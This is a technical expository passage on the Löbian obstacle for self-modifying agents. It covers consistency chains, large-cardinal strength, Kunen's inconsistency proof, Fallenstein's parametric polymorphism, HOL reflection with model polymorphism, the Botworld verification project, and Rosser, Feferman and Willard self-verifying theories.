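This requires assuming that every Pₘ is consistent, which does not follow from the consistency of B. A counterexample is the theory W, which is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". A chain built on W fails immediately, since T₀ would prove Con(T₁) and therefore Con(W), which W refutes.

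The assumption holds if B is Σ1-sound, by the same argument as for PA. For Zₖ, it also follows from the consistency of Zₖ₊₁. So the self-referring condition requires no more trust than the version that uses Zₖ₊₁ as the reference theory, and possibly less.

| Base theory B | Theory in the condition | Result for the consistency chain |
|---|---|---|
| PA | ZFC | consistent if ZFC is |
| ZFC | ZFC | inconsistent |
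| ZFC with one inaccessible | ZFC | inconsistent |
| ZFC with k inaccessibles | ZFC with k + 1 inaccessibles | consistent if the theory in the condition is |
| ZFC with k inaccessibles | the chain's own T₀ | consistent if every Pₘ is |

### Why an agent cannot prove its way up

If ZFC is consistent, an agent that starts with ZFC and requires a proof of its successor's consistency cannot give the successor the added axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists. Let T be the agent's theory and S the successor's, and suppose that T proves that S contains T, as it does whenever S is T with a new axiom. If T proved Con(S), it would also prove Con(T), because a contradiction in T would be a contradiction in S. By Gödel's second theorem, T would then be inconsistent. A consistent agent with this requirement can therefore never give a successor its own theory plus a new axiom, however harmless the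 axiom is.

For some axioms, the agent can at least prove that adding them creates no new risk of inconsistency. Meadows gives the standard example, the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel proved that if ZFC is consistent, it remains so with this hypothesis added, and Paul Cohen proved the same for its negation in 1963. An agent that already relies on ZFC could add either one if it relaxed its rule to accept such proofs of relative consistency.

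If Z₁, which is ZFC plus an inaccessible cardinal, is consistent, then ZFC cannot prove even the relative consistency statement Con(ZFC) → Con(Z₁). If ZFC proved it, Z₁ would prove it too. Since Z₁ also proves Con(ZFC), it would then prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent Z₁.

The consistency strength of an agent's theory limits which successors it can approve, whether or not its axioms mention sets. An agent that uses PA + Con(Z₁) has no axioms about infinite sets, but it can approve a successor that uses Z₁ and so believes in an inaccessible cardinal. It can do this only because its designers gave it the assumption that Z₁ is consistent. Whenever an agent proves that its successor's theory is consistent, that theory is strictly weaker than its own by the criterion for consistency strength above. A large-cardinal axiom that goes beyond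 what the designers assumed has to come from some other kind of reasoning, such as the reasoning that leads set theorists to trust the large-cardinal hierarchy.

### Are natural theories well-ordered?

When set theorists compare two theories that they study for their own sake, they can usually show that one is at least as strong as the other, even if the theories come from unrelated parts of mathematics. John Steel conjectures that every natural extension of ZFC has the same consistency strength as ZFC with some large-cardinal axiom, and that these strengths are *well-ordered*. This means any two are comparable and no sequence of them descends forever. Peter Koellner makes a similar claim about a closely related measure, which compares theories by whether one can interpret the other.

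If natural theories are well-ordered by consistency strength, an endless line of agents cannot use only natural theories. Each agent proves the consistency of its successor's theory, so the strengths keep falling, and well-ordered strengths can fall only finitely many times. This limit does not apply to the consistency chain, because its self-referential theories are artificial. Walsh (2021) notes in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories* that some pairs of theories are not comparable in strength, though all known examples are artificial in the same way.

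Hamkins gives an exception of this sort for PA. Let η be the sentence stating that for every proof of η in PA + Con(PA), there is a proof of ¬η with a smaller Gödel number. The theories PA + η and PA + ¬η are incomparable, and both are stronger than PA. Walsh attributes to the philosopher Penelope Maddy the rule that set theorists should prefer axioms that increase strength. An agent that applied this rule to every sentence would adopt both η and ¬η. The rule is workable only if it can be restricted to natural axioms, where no such pair is known, but nobody has a precise definition of "natural".

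The ordering has a second consequence that bears on the agents' goals. According to Steel, whom Walsh quotes, natural theories do not disagree about arithmetic as they become stronger. Any consistent theory that contains Q proves only true Π1 sentences, so agreement on those is unsurprising. But natural theories also agree on sentences such as "the button is eventually pressed", about which consistent theories can disagree. Meadows traces this agreement to the methods set theorists use to compare a natural theory with a large-cardinal axiom. They usually turn a model of one into a model of the other without changing the natural numbers, so the two models agree on every sentence of arithmetic.

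The evidence for well-ordering consists of examples, and it has gaps. Set theorists expect the proper forcing axiom, a principle about extending the universe of sets, to have the same strength as a supercompact cardinal, but Meadows mentions that proving this is a long-standing open problem.

### Hamkins's counterexamples and the replies

Hamkins tries to find natural, or nearly natural, exceptions. He begins with statements of the form "there are n inaccessible cardinals", which are as natural as large-cardinal axioms get, and lets a computer program determine n. The program searches for a proof, in some strong set theory, that it does not output exactly a certain finite list. If it finds one, it outputs exactly that list.

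If the strong theory is consistent, the program never finds a proof, because it would then refute a theorem of that theory by a finite computation. So the theory cannot rule out any finite list of outputs, and for each list it has a model in which the program produces exactly that list. Let f(n) be the program's output for input n. In one model, f(1) is 0 and f(2) has no value. In this model, ZFC with "there are f(1) inaccessible cardinals" is consistent, but ZFC with "there are f(2) inaccessible cardinals" is not, because ZFC can verify that f(2) has no value. In another model, f(2) is 0 and f(1) has no value, so only the second of these two theories is consistent. Therefore, neither one's consistency implies the other's.

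The program in fact never produces an output, so one might object that these axioms are not about any number. Hamkins therefore also considers "there are at least as many inaccessible cardinals as the number of steps the program runs". If the program runs forever, this means there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. These statements are also incomparable.

Meadows replies that in reality the program runs forever on every input, so the revised axioms all assert that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. They differ only in models with nonstandard numbers, where the program stops after a nonstandard number of steps and the axioms have a different meaning. He also objects that someone who uses such an axiom may be unable to find out how many cardinals it asserts, since that can require solving the halting problem.

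In a different example, Hamkins describes a *cautious enumeration* of ZFC, which lists the axioms one by one but stops if a proof is found, from the axioms listed so far, that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC does not prove its own inconsistency, the list never stops and contains exactly the axioms of ZFC. But ZFC does not prove that the list never stops, and "the theory on this list is consistent" is strictly weaker than Con(ZFC). A more cautious list also stops at a proof that ZFC + Con(ZFC) is inconsistent, and its consistency statement is weaker still. Continuing this way gives an endless sequence of ever weaker consistency statements, all for lists with the same axioms. Hamkins argues that the lists are natural because mathematicians would stop and reconsider if they found such a proof.

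Meadows quotes Steel's objection that mathematicians would look for the mistaken idea behind the axioms and retreat to a theory without it, rather than simply keep the axioms listed so far. Meadows adds that ZFC cannot prove that the cautious list is infinite, which he finds odd in a description of ZFC.

The cautious lists resemble the chains for agents, since both contain a safety condition that is never triggered if nothing is wrong with set theory. But the lists do not provide a new line of successors. Every list contains the axioms of ZFC, and Gödel's second theorem applies to any algorithm that lists these axioms. So ZFC does not prove the consistency statement for any of the lists, and an agent that uses ZFC cannot approve a successor that uses one of them.

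Meadows does not claim to have refuted Hamkins. He concedes that the defender has the easier task, since without a definition of "natural" the defender only has to raise doubts about each example. Hamkins suspects confirmation bias, because the main tools for comparing large-cardinal theories provably cannot reveal incomparable ones. Meadows gives a related result, that no counterexample can come from transitive models, the well-behaved models that set theorists prefer. The many successful comparisons are therefore weaker evidence for the well-ordering than they appear, since researchers using these tools would have found few exceptions even if there were many.

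Designers of chains can leave this dispute open, because they need some consistent theory above the base theory whether or not all theories are linearly ordered. As Hamkins points out, any two consistent theories S and T have a common upper bound, which one obtains by assuming Con(S) and Con(T) together. The consistency of the theories on the ladder matters more, and the ordering does not guarantee it. The ordering implies only that if one theory is inconsistent, so are all the stronger ones.

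### A rung that broke

Set theorists have already had to give up one large-cardinal axiom in this way. The strongest axioms assert the existence of an *elementary embedding*, a map j from the universe V of all sets into a class M of sets such that any formula true of x in V is true of j(x) in M. If j moves anything, it moves some ordinal, and the smallest ordinal it moves is its *critical point*. As Lücke explains, a cardinal is measurable exactly if it is the critical point of such an embedding, and requiring M to contain more of V gives stronger axioms. The natural limit is to require M to be all of V, and a critical point of an embedding from V into V is called a *Reinhardt cardinal*, after William Reinhardt.

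Kenneth Kunen proved in 1971 that ZFC refutes the existence of a Reinhardt cardinal, which is the critical point of a nontrivial elementary embedding j from the universe V to itself. Lücke gives a short version of the proof. Let κ be the critical point of j, and let λ be the limit of κ, j(κ), j(j(κ)) and so on. Then j(λ) = λ.

1. By a theorem of Paul Erdős and András Hajnal, there is a function f that assigns an ordinal below λ to each countably infinite set of ordinals below λ, with a special property. If A is any set of λ many ordinals below λ, then f takes every value below λ on the countably infinite subsets of A.
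2. Since j preserves truth and j(λ) = λ, the function j(f) has the same property.
3. Let A be the set of all j(α) with α below λ. It has λ many elements, so some countably infinite subset y of A satisfies j(f)(y) = κ.
4. Let x be the set of ordinals that j sends to elements of y. Since x is countable, j(x) = y. So κ = j(f)(j(x)) = j(f(x)), which means that κ is a value of j.
5. But j leaves every ordinal below κ where it is and sends κ and all larger ordinals to ordinals above κ. So κ is not a value of j, which is a contradiction.

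ZF and ZFC have the same consistency strength, but adding the same axiom to both can change this. Kunen's argument shows that ZFC with a Reinhardt cardinal is inconsistent, but it does not refute the axiom in ZF because it uses choice, through the theorem of Erdős and Hajnal. Lücke mentions recent work in ZF on related cardinals that choice would rule out. A designer whose reference theory includes axioms this strong therefore cannot treat ZF and ZFC as interchangeable.

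It is unclear whether anyone had fully endorsed the axiom. *Davis's honor roll* (Zach, 2021), a message about logicians whose theories turned out to be inconsistent, reports a discussion of whether Reinhardt had proposed it or only raised it as a question. Zach's list also includes one of Bertrand Russell's theories and the 1971 version of Per Martin-Löf's type theory, so experts have certainly proposed inconsistent theories in earnest.

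Kunen's theorem also rules out axioms only slightly stronger than some that survived it. In a version that Lücke states, no V_(λ+2) has a nontrivial elementary embedding into itself, meaning one that moves some set. Set theorists still study the axiom that some V_(λ+1), one stage lower, has such an embedding. The Reinhardt axiom had looked like the next step in a regular progression, and nothing in the ordering of the weaker axioms showed that it would fail.

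An inconsistent axiom does much less damage to a chain if it is only in the reference theory than if it is in the base theory. In the base theory, it lets every agent prove that any action achieves its goal, which removes all protection. To see the effect in the reference theory, take a consistency chain with ZFC as the base theory and ZFC with a Reinhardt cardinal as the reference theory, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in the reference theory. T₀ then has the same theorems as ZFC with n successive consistency statements, so the chain is a finite descent with n generations. Even the shortest formal version of Kunen's argument presumably has thousands of symbols, so n would have thousands of digits. No physical line of agents would last that many generations, so the agents could go on certifying their successors with a condition about a theory already known to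 be inconsistent.

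## Reflection with a step counter and with large cardinals

Every agent in the chains so far uses a different theory from its parent. Fallenstein also found a way for all of them to use the same one. It adds to the language of PA a constant κ, which stands for some natural number that the axioms never specify. (This κ is not a cardinal.) The theory PA(κ) consists of PA in the larger language and, for every formula φ, which may mention κ, the axiom

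for every x, if κ > 0 and PA(κ) proves φ(κ, x), then φ(κ − 1, x).

The axiom refers to its own theory, which the diagonal lemma again allows. *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* introduces the idea and calls it *parametric polymorphism*, after the programming term for code that works unchanged on data of any type.

If φ does not mention κ, the axiom becomes "if κ > 0 and PA(κ) proves φ, then φ". Without the condition κ > 0, PA(κ) would prove every such φ, by Löb's theorem. Taking φ to be 0 = 1 gives κ > 0 → Con(PA(κ)), so by Gödel's second theorem PA(κ) cannot prove κ > 0 unless it is inconsistent.

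### Why the theory is sound

Every theorem of PA(κ) is true whatever natural number κ stands for. We prove this outside PA(κ), by induction on κ.

1. Let κ be 0. The added axioms all have the false condition κ > 0, so they are true. PA's axioms are true as well, and the rules of inference preserve truth, so every theorem is true.
2. Suppose every theorem is true when κ is n, and now let κ be n + 1. Take one of the added axioms, and suppose that PA(κ) proves φ(κ, x). This theorem is true when κ is n, so φ(n, x) is true. Since n is now κ − 1, the axiom's conclusion holds.
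3. So all the axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and therefore all the theorems are too.

In step 2, the value of κ does not affect whether PA(κ) proves φ(κ, x), because a proof is only a string of symbols.

The induction also shows that if PA(κ) proves a sentence φ(κ), then each theory PA+n in the sequence PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on proves φ(n). In particular, the case n = 0 shows that if PA(κ) proves a sentence of ordinary arithmetic, which doesn't mention κ, then PA proves it too.

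### An agent that accepts its own code

*How to cheat Löb's Theorem* uses the example of a game against an opponent named Professor Quirrell. In each round, Quirrell shows the player the source code of a program. The player can take the winnings and stop, double the score and go on, or self-destruct and lose everything. If the player doubles, the program just shown becomes the next player, and Quirrell shows it another program. Quirrell tries to get a player to self-destruct. A player should therefore accept a program, by doubling, only if that program never self-destructs and accepts only programs with this same property.

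A program is *safe for n steps* if, whatever programs Quirrell shows, self-destruction cannot occur within n moves, starting with the program's own move. Every program is safe for 0 steps. A program is safe for n + 1 steps if and only if it never self-destructs on its own move and accepts only programs safe for n steps.

Let the player be a program A that searches through a fixed, enormous number of theorems of PA(κ). It accepts a program q if it finds the theorem "q is safe for κ steps", and otherwise takes its winnings. PA(κ) proves that A itself is safe for κ steps:

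1. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove, so suppose that κ > 0.
2. A never self-destructs, as its code shows.
3. If A accepts q, then PA(κ) proves that q is safe for κ steps. By the added axiom, q is safe for κ − 1 steps.
4. So A accepts only programs that are safe for κ − 1 steps, which makes A safe for κ steps.

This proof is short enough for A to find, so A accepts its own code when Quirrell presents it. A will also accept a version of itself that searches further, because the argument doesn't depend on how many theorems A examines. But a player that uses PA+7 would not accept its own code.

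The axiom needs the variable x because step 3 has to cover every program q at once. An earlier version lacked x, and according to the post, the argument failed for that reason.

The table shows four generations of players if κ is 3 for the first one.

| Generation | Finite sequence | With the constant | Value of κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PA+3 | PA(κ) | 3 |
| 2 | PA+2 | PA(κ) | 2 |
| 3 | PA+1 | PA(κ) | 1 |
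| 4 | PA | PA(κ) | 0 |

The number in the last column falls, as the theories in the finite sequence do, but none of the programs contains it. The same four programs also fit a table that starts from 1,000,000, so the line of players can continue as long as Quirrell likes.

### What the agent cannot know

Since PA(κ) is sound for every value of κ, we can conclude that A is safe for any number of steps. A cannot conclude this itself, because it proves only that its successor is safe for κ steps and cannot prove that κ is greater than 0. If κ is 0, the theorem does not guarantee safety for even one step. To infer safety for ten steps, A would need to know that κ is at least 10.

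We cannot tell the agents that κ is large by adding κ > 0 to the theory and letting the self-referring axiom cover proofs that use this addition. The theory would then prove its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent. The soundness proof breaks down at its first step, because κ > 0 is false when κ is 0. An axiom stating that the theory's theorems hold for *every* value of κ would fail too, because for sentences without κ it is exactly the implication □φ → φ.

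We can give the information to the first agent alone by adding the axioms κ > 0, κ > 1, κ > 2 and so on to PA(κ), without changing what the self-referring axiom refers to. The resulting theory is consistent, because any one proof uses only finitely many of the new axioms, and it proves everything that any PA+n proves. But an agent using it could not certify a successor with the same additions, just as the first agent in the consistency chain could not pass on Con(ZFC).

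So the agents' goals have to mention κ. A goal of the form "for every t, H(t)", where H(t) concerns what happens at time t, becomes "for every t below κ, H(t)". The agent's designers know that if the agent proves this, soundness for every κ guarantees the original goal. The agent itself does not need to know that.

H(t) can be any arithmetical statement, which gives these agents an advantage over those in the consistency chain. Suppose an agent may start one of the Goodstein machines described earlier at each step, and the goal is that every such machine eventually switches off. If κ is 0, the goal for κ steps is trivial. If κ is above 0, the added axiom gives the agent the soundness schema for PA, from which it can prove that all Goodstein sequences reach 0. Every agent in the line can therefore approve the machine, and unlike the agents in Herreshoff's chain, none of them proves anything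 false.

The goal that someone eventually presses a button does not divide into steps in this way. The closest version is "if κ > 0, someone presses the button within κ steps". Since the theory is sound when κ is 1, an agent can prove this only if the button is pressed at the first step. This prevents endless procrastination but also rules out delaying for a good reason.

A transfinite version allows some of this waiting by letting κ stand for an ordinal. κ − 1 is then not always defined, since ω has no immediate predecessor, so the axiom's conclusion must be that φ holds for every ordinal below κ. Induction over ordinals shows that the theory is sound. An agent whose κ is ω can delay choosing a deadline, but once it chooses one, only finitely many steps remain.

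An adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that had MIRI's papers reviewed in 2016, suggested starting with PA+n for some huge n, so that agents could build successors to any finite depth. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied that this helps in a sense but misses the purpose of the research. MIRI was interested in the obstacle as a sign that the best available models of abstract reasoning can't handle reasoning about themselves, and had no plans to run arithmetical agents. Parametric polymorphism does a little more than a large n, since a parent and its successor can run identical code, but the agent still lacks the general trust in its own theory that its designers have.

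### Reflection inside a theorem prover

In PA(κ), trust comes from an axiom. Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015) instead proves statements of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" from the assumption that a very large collection exists, and a computer checks the proofs.

Higher-order logic (HOL) gives every expression a type, such as the natural numbers or the functions from numbers to numbers. Unlike PA, it can quantify over functions and predicates as well as numbers. HOL4 is a computer program for writing and checking proofs in this logic.

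The work involves two copies of HOL. *Outer HOL* is the logic in which HOL4 proves its theorems. *Inner HOL* is the same logic as an object of study. Its formulas are data trees, which take the place of Gödel numbers. For instance, the outer expression Suc x, "the number after x", corresponds to an inner tree with one branch for the name "Suc" and another for the variable "x". Outer HOL defines which inner formulas have proofs.

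We need two results to get from "inner HOL proves the copy of φ" to φ itself. The first is a soundness theorem: whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of its axioms. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues had already given a computer-checked proof of this in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, including the rules for introducing definitions. But the theorem is only about truth in a model, where the "numbers" are certain sets and "Suc" is a function on those sets. The second result is Fallenstein and Kumar's main contribution, a model in which the copy of φ is true exactly when φ is.

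### The universe of sets and the embedding

Each type of inner HOL stands for a set, so a model needs a universe of sets. Fallenstein and Kumar represent this universe by a type variable, μ. They assume that the objects of type μ have a membership relation that satisfies the usual principles for pairs, unions, power sets and so on, and that one of these sets is infinite. HOL cannot prove that such a type exists, because it would then have a model of itself and would prove its own consistency.

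Next they define an embedding, a function that sends each outer object to an element of μ that represents it. For every type, the embedding must match its objects one to one with the elements of some set in the universe. Any such set will do, so they pick an arbitrary suitable embedding and attach a label for the type to keep objects of different types from sharing a representative. Truth values and functions are exceptions because the model prescribes their representatives.

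The embedding cannot cover μ itself. If it did, some set x in the universe would have as many elements as the whole universe. But the power set of x has more elements than x, and all elements of the power set belong to the universe, so the universe must have more elements than x.

A program then proves a *certificate theorem* for any given formula that does not involve μ. The theorem states that the meaning of the inner copy in the model is the representative of the outer original. The program starts with the smallest parts of the formula and works upward. To handle Suc x, for example, it combines the theorems for Suc and for x. When the formula contains user-defined concepts, the program repeats their definitions in inner HOL and adjusts the model so that each name has the corresponding meaning. The program has about 1,800 lines of code, plus about 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

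In the paper's simplest example, φ is the statement that 0 is not the successor of any number.

1. Suppose that inner HOL proves the copy of φ.
2. By the soundness theorem, the copy is true in the model.
3. By the certificate theorem, its truth value in the model represents the truth value of φ.
4. So φ is true.

One can prove this φ directly, but the same steps work for any other formula without μ, even a false one. If φ is "1 is not the successor of any number", the result is a proof that inner HOL does not prove φ. The method also yields the general form with a variable: for every number v, if inner HOL proves φ(v), then φ(v). An agent needs this soundness schema for its successor, and the method proves it one formula at a time.

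All this depends on the assumption about μ. Fallenstein and Kumar show that it follows if μ is as large as an inaccessible cardinal, whose smaller sets form a model of ZFC, and larger than HOL's basic infinite type. They wanted the assumption to have the same content as one that set theorists know well, as some assurance that their own list of principles for sets contains no mistake. They proved only this direction, and HOL needs less than an inaccessible cardinal. Their list omits the axiom of replacement, for example, so the sets that appear before stage ω + ω already satisfy the list.

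### Why the assumption cannot go inside

The successor in this setup reasons in inner HOL, and its proofs can use only the ordinary axioms of HOL. Its parent also assumes an inaccessible cardinal, so the successor cannot use the parent's argument to trust a successor of its own.

Could we put the assumption into the formula? Let φ be "if μ is inaccessible, then ψ". This formula involves μ, so the program would have to embed μ in itself, and the resulting theorem would have the impossible condition that μ is smaller than μ. With another type variable, ν, in the formula, the result is usable:

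if μ and ν are inaccessible, ν is smaller than μ, and inner HOL proves "if ν is inaccessible, then ψ", then ψ.

The inner proof can now assume one inaccessible cardinal, but the outer theorem assumes two. Repeating the construction lets the inner proof assume n, with n + 1 assumed by the outer theorem. By Gödel's second theorem, the two numbers can never be equal. An agent that starts with seven inaccessible cardinals would again run out after seven generations.

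### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein and Kumar get further by making the number of cardinals a variable. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) traces this technique, *model polymorphism*, to an earlier report on reasoning about self-improving agents. Let LCA(t) mean that μ is at the top of a tower of t increasingly large inaccessible cardinals. More exactly, LCA(0) means only that HOL's basic infinite type fits into μ, and LCA(t + 1) means that μ is inaccessible and has a smaller part for which LCA(t) holds.

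Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file, but can replace itself with an updated version. If every update had to keep the original replacement mechanism, including its proof checker, the designers could verify that mechanism once and for all. The harder case is an update that may change the mechanism too. Let Safe(t, v) mean that system v, together with any updates it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The initial system v₀ installs an update v only after checking an inner HOL proof of

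for every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar prove that whenever inner HOL proves this statement, the following is true:

for every t, if LCA(t + 1), then Safe(t, v).

To see why, suppose LCA(t + 1) holds. Then μ is inaccessible and can serve as the universe for a model of inner HOL. μ also has a smaller part for which LCA(t) holds, and because this part is smaller than μ, some set in the universe has exactly its elements. We interpret inner HOL's μ as that set, so LCA(t) is true in the model. Inner HOL proves that LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v), so Safe(t, v) is true in the model and, by the embedding, outside it. The proof may use a slightly different model for each t, which is roughly where the name comes from.

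Reflection has cost one inaccessible cardinal, but installing an update also uses up one of the updates for which the system must be safe.

| Stage | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The proof that v₀ demands for an update v | LCA(t) | Safe(t, v) |
| What reflection gives for v | LCA(t + 1) | Safe(t, v) |
| What follows for v₀ | LCA(t + 1) | Safe(t + 1, v₀) |

The last row follows because v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates if every update it permits is safe for t. Designers must verify the case of no updates separately, by checking how v₀ behaves before it replaces itself. Together, the two cases give "for every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v₀)", which is the kind of statement that v₀ requires for an update. Each new version can justify its own replacement mechanism by the same argument, in the same logic.

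The number t plays the same role as κ in PA(κ), but the agent's uncertainty is now about sets. The agent knows that the system is safe for t updates if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, but it cannot prove that these cardinals exist. To conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates, the designers must assume LCA(t) for every t. Adding this assumption to the logic that all versions share would bring back the problem with κ > 0.

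Fallenstein and Kumar point out that the assumption holds in a model built from a Mahlo cardinal, and that a Mahlo cardinal is much more than necessary, since an inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many others below it would be enough. The paper describes a Mahlo cardinal as an inaccessible κ with κ many inaccessible cardinals up to it. Every Mahlo cardinal has this property, but so do some smaller cardinals. In the chains of the previous section, a large-cardinal axiom was dangerous because it let the agents prove too much about their own future. Model polymorphism uses the cardinals only to supply models, and has no condition that agents could prove from such an axiom.

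Milawa, a theorem prover that Fallenstein and Kumar discuss, can replace its whole proof checker without assuming any large cardinals. It requires a proof that the old checker could prove every sentence the new one accepts. This claim is only about which sentences have proofs, not whether they are true, so Löb's theorem does not prevent Milawa from proving it. But this requirement means a new checker can never prove anything the old one couldn't. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest an extensible version of HOL that would require only a proof that the new checker's theorems are true.

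### From the library to a working agent

The 2015 software proves reflection theorems, including those for model polymorphism, but it contains no system that replaces itself. One of Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers pointed out that the paper has no case study, so the method might fail at a larger scale in ways that are hard to predict. The reviewer also noticed that HOL contained a definition of an inner proof but apparently no executable checker for one. The operating system in the example has to run such a checker on every proposed update, so a definition of "provable" is not enough. Soares agreed with this assessment.

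Kumar and colleagues had already produced some of what was missing, in another form. They had generated an implementation of HOL's inference rules in the programming language CakeML and proved that it follows those rules. A self-replacing agent would have to combine such a program with the reflection theorems. Kumar led a follow-on project, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, to find out how hard that is.

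*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) described the project's state in January 2017. The test environment was Botworld, a grid world whose robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy each other. The task was to construct a robot that can turn itself into a provably safe robot of the same general design, with a suggester and a verifier as in Fallenstein and Soares's model. The team had formalised Botworld, designed the agent and partly proved it correct. The library for model polymorphism and Candle, a theorem prover meant to verify itself, were still unfinished.

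Two difficulties had slowed the work. The verifier should run any suggester program it is given, but verified methods for running code supplied as data were still a research topic, so the team pasted the suggester's code into the agent instead. The proofs were also very large. A suggester's proof must include an internal copy of Botworld, a definition of the robot's utility function and all the machinery of model polymorphism, and the time the reflection library needed grew faster than the number of definitions. A second library, which takes as many definitions as possible as axioms, partly remedied this.

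Kumar and Fallenstein concluded that a self-improving Botworld agent looked possible but would take more effort than they had expected. They estimated that it would take another four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the software the agent builds on.

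## Consistency statements that a theory can prove about itself

Gödel's second theorem concerns one sentence, Con(T), which uses the ordinary definition of a proof, and it covers only theories with enough arithmetic. If we change the definition, weaken the arithmetic or replace the sentence, a theory can sometimes prove a statement that looks like its own consistency. An agent A1 that wants a successor A0 with the same theory could use such a statement only if it fits A1's argument for building A0. In step 1 of that argument, A1 describes which proofs A0's checker accepts. In step 2, A1 infers b → G, "if A0 takes action b, then G", from the existence of an accepted proof.

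### Rosser's and Feferman's definitions of proof

In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser changed the definition of a proof to prove Gödel's first theorem without assuming ω-consistency. A number p is a *Rosser proof* of φ if p codes a PA-proof of φ and no smaller number codes a PA-proof of ¬φ. PA proves that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof. Some number q codes an ordinary PA-proof of 0 ≠ 1. No number above q can be a Rosser proof of 0 = 1, because q is smaller and codes a proof of the negation. PA can check one at a time that the numbers up to q don't code proofs of 0 = 1.

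If PA is consistent, an ordinary number is a Rosser proof exactly when it is a proof, since PA never proves both a sentence and its negation. So the derivability condition D1 still holds: when PA proves φ, it also proves that φ has a Rosser proof. But D2 (if φ → ψ and φ have proofs, so does ψ) and D3 (if φ has a proof, PA proves that it has one) cannot both hold for Rosser proofs. If they did, the proof of Löb's theorem would still work, and PA would prove 0 = 1.

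D2 can fail in nonstandard models. In a model where some element codes a "proof" of 0 = 1, every sentence and its negation both have "proofs", and the one with the smaller "proof" has a Rosser proof. D2 fails if φ → ψ and φ each have smaller "proofs" than their negations but ¬ψ has a smaller "proof" than ψ, which may happen. If the proofs are numbered so that this never happens, D3 must fail instead.

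A0's checker could apply Rosser's test, although it would have to examine every number smaller than the proof in question, but step 2 fails. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence R that PA proves equivalent to "R has no Rosser proof". Suppose PA proved "if R has a Rosser proof, then R". PA would then prove that if R had a Rosser proof, R would be true and so would have no Rosser proof. It would follow in PA that R has no Rosser proof, so PA would prove R. By D1, PA would also prove that R has a Rosser proof, which is a contradiction. Since R is a Π1 sentence, A1 lacks a general form of step 2 even for Π1 sentences, for which a proof of ordinary consistency is enough to give step 2.

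Solomon Feferman's *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting* (1960) changes the definition of "axiom" used in the consistency statement. Under one such definition, an axiom of PA counts only if it and all the axioms with smaller Gödel numbers are jointly consistent. PA proves that no contradiction follows from the axioms that count. A proof of 0 = 1 would use finitely many of them, and since the one with the largest Gödel number counts, all the axioms up to it are consistent and cannot prove 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, every axiom counts, so the theorems stay the same.

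D1 holds for this definition because PA is reflexive, meaning it proves the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms. D2 holds because joining two proofs from axioms that count gives another such proof. D3 must therefore fail. The statement "φ has a proof from axioms that count" includes a claim that certain axioms are consistent, so it does not have the Σ1 form "some number passes this mechanical check", and Σ1-completeness does not apply to it.

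Step 2 works surprisingly well here. PA proves that every Π1 sentence φ with a proof of Feferman's kind is true. If φ were false, Q would refute it. Q's few axioms all count, so φ's proof and Q's refutation would together give a contradiction from axioms that count, and PA proves that this cannot happen.

This agent's difficulty is in step 1. A0's checker can confirm that a line is an axiom of PA, but no mechanical test confirms that the axioms up to that line are consistent. A1 therefore knows only that A0 has found an ordinary proof. A1 would need Con(PA) to conclude in general that such a proof uses only axioms that count. A0 could attach a second PA-proof showing that the axioms in the first are consistent, which exists because PA is reflexive. But A1 would then have to infer that the axioms are consistent from the fact that PA proves it, which is again step 2 for ordinary proofs.

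Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, recalls that Feferman described such definitions as capturing provability numerically but not intensionally. They pick out the right numbers without expressing what it is to be a proof. An agent that reasons about a successor's future proofs needs a definition that does express this.

### Arithmetic in which numbers may run out

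Willard keeps a recognisable notion of proof and weakens the arithmetic. He starts from a sentence that Stephen Kleene considered, which can be added to any theory: "There is no proof of 0 = 1 from the theory together with this sentence." The enlarged theory proves its own consistency trivially, because its consistency is an axiom. By Gödel's second theorem, adding the sentence to PA produces an inconsistent theory. Willard looks for theories weak enough to stay consistent when the sentence is added.

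His theories lack the axiom that any two numbers have a product, and some also lack the corresponding axiom for sums. They use operations that never give a result larger than their inputs, such as subtraction, division and taking the larger of two numbers. Laws of addition are stated only for sums that exist. For example, whenever z is the sum of x and y, it is also the sum of y and x. The theories can prove all of PA's Π1 theorems when these are stated in this form. The weakest theories do not even prove that every number has a successor, so they have models with a last number.

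Roughly, this helps because of how proofs are coded as numbers. Joining two proofs, as D2 requires, puts the digits of one code after the digits of the other, and the result is about as large as the product of the two codes. A theory that does not prove that products always exist therefore cannot prove in general that the joined proof exists.

How much arithmetic a theory can keep depends on the kind of proof its consistency statement is about. An ordinary proof can establish a lemma and then apply it by modus ponens. A *semantic tableau* starts from the negation of the theorem and breaks the assumptions into simpler parts until every case contains a contradiction. It cannot use lemmas, so it is sometimes enormously longer than an ordinary proof. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, surveys which combinations of arithmetic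 and proof type are possible.

| Operations that always have a result, by axiom | Can the theory prove that ordinary proofs yield no contradiction? | Can it prove this for tableaux? |
|---|---|---|
| none of successor, addition and multiplication | some theories can | some theories can |
| successor and addition | no | some theories can |
| successor, addition and multiplication | no | no natural theory can |

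The negative answers for ordinary proofs come from work by Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay, and apply to consistent theories that contain the usual laws for the operations. Willard keeps "I am consistent" as an axiom, even where one might hope to derive it, because a tableau can use an axiom, but not a theorem, at an intermediate step.

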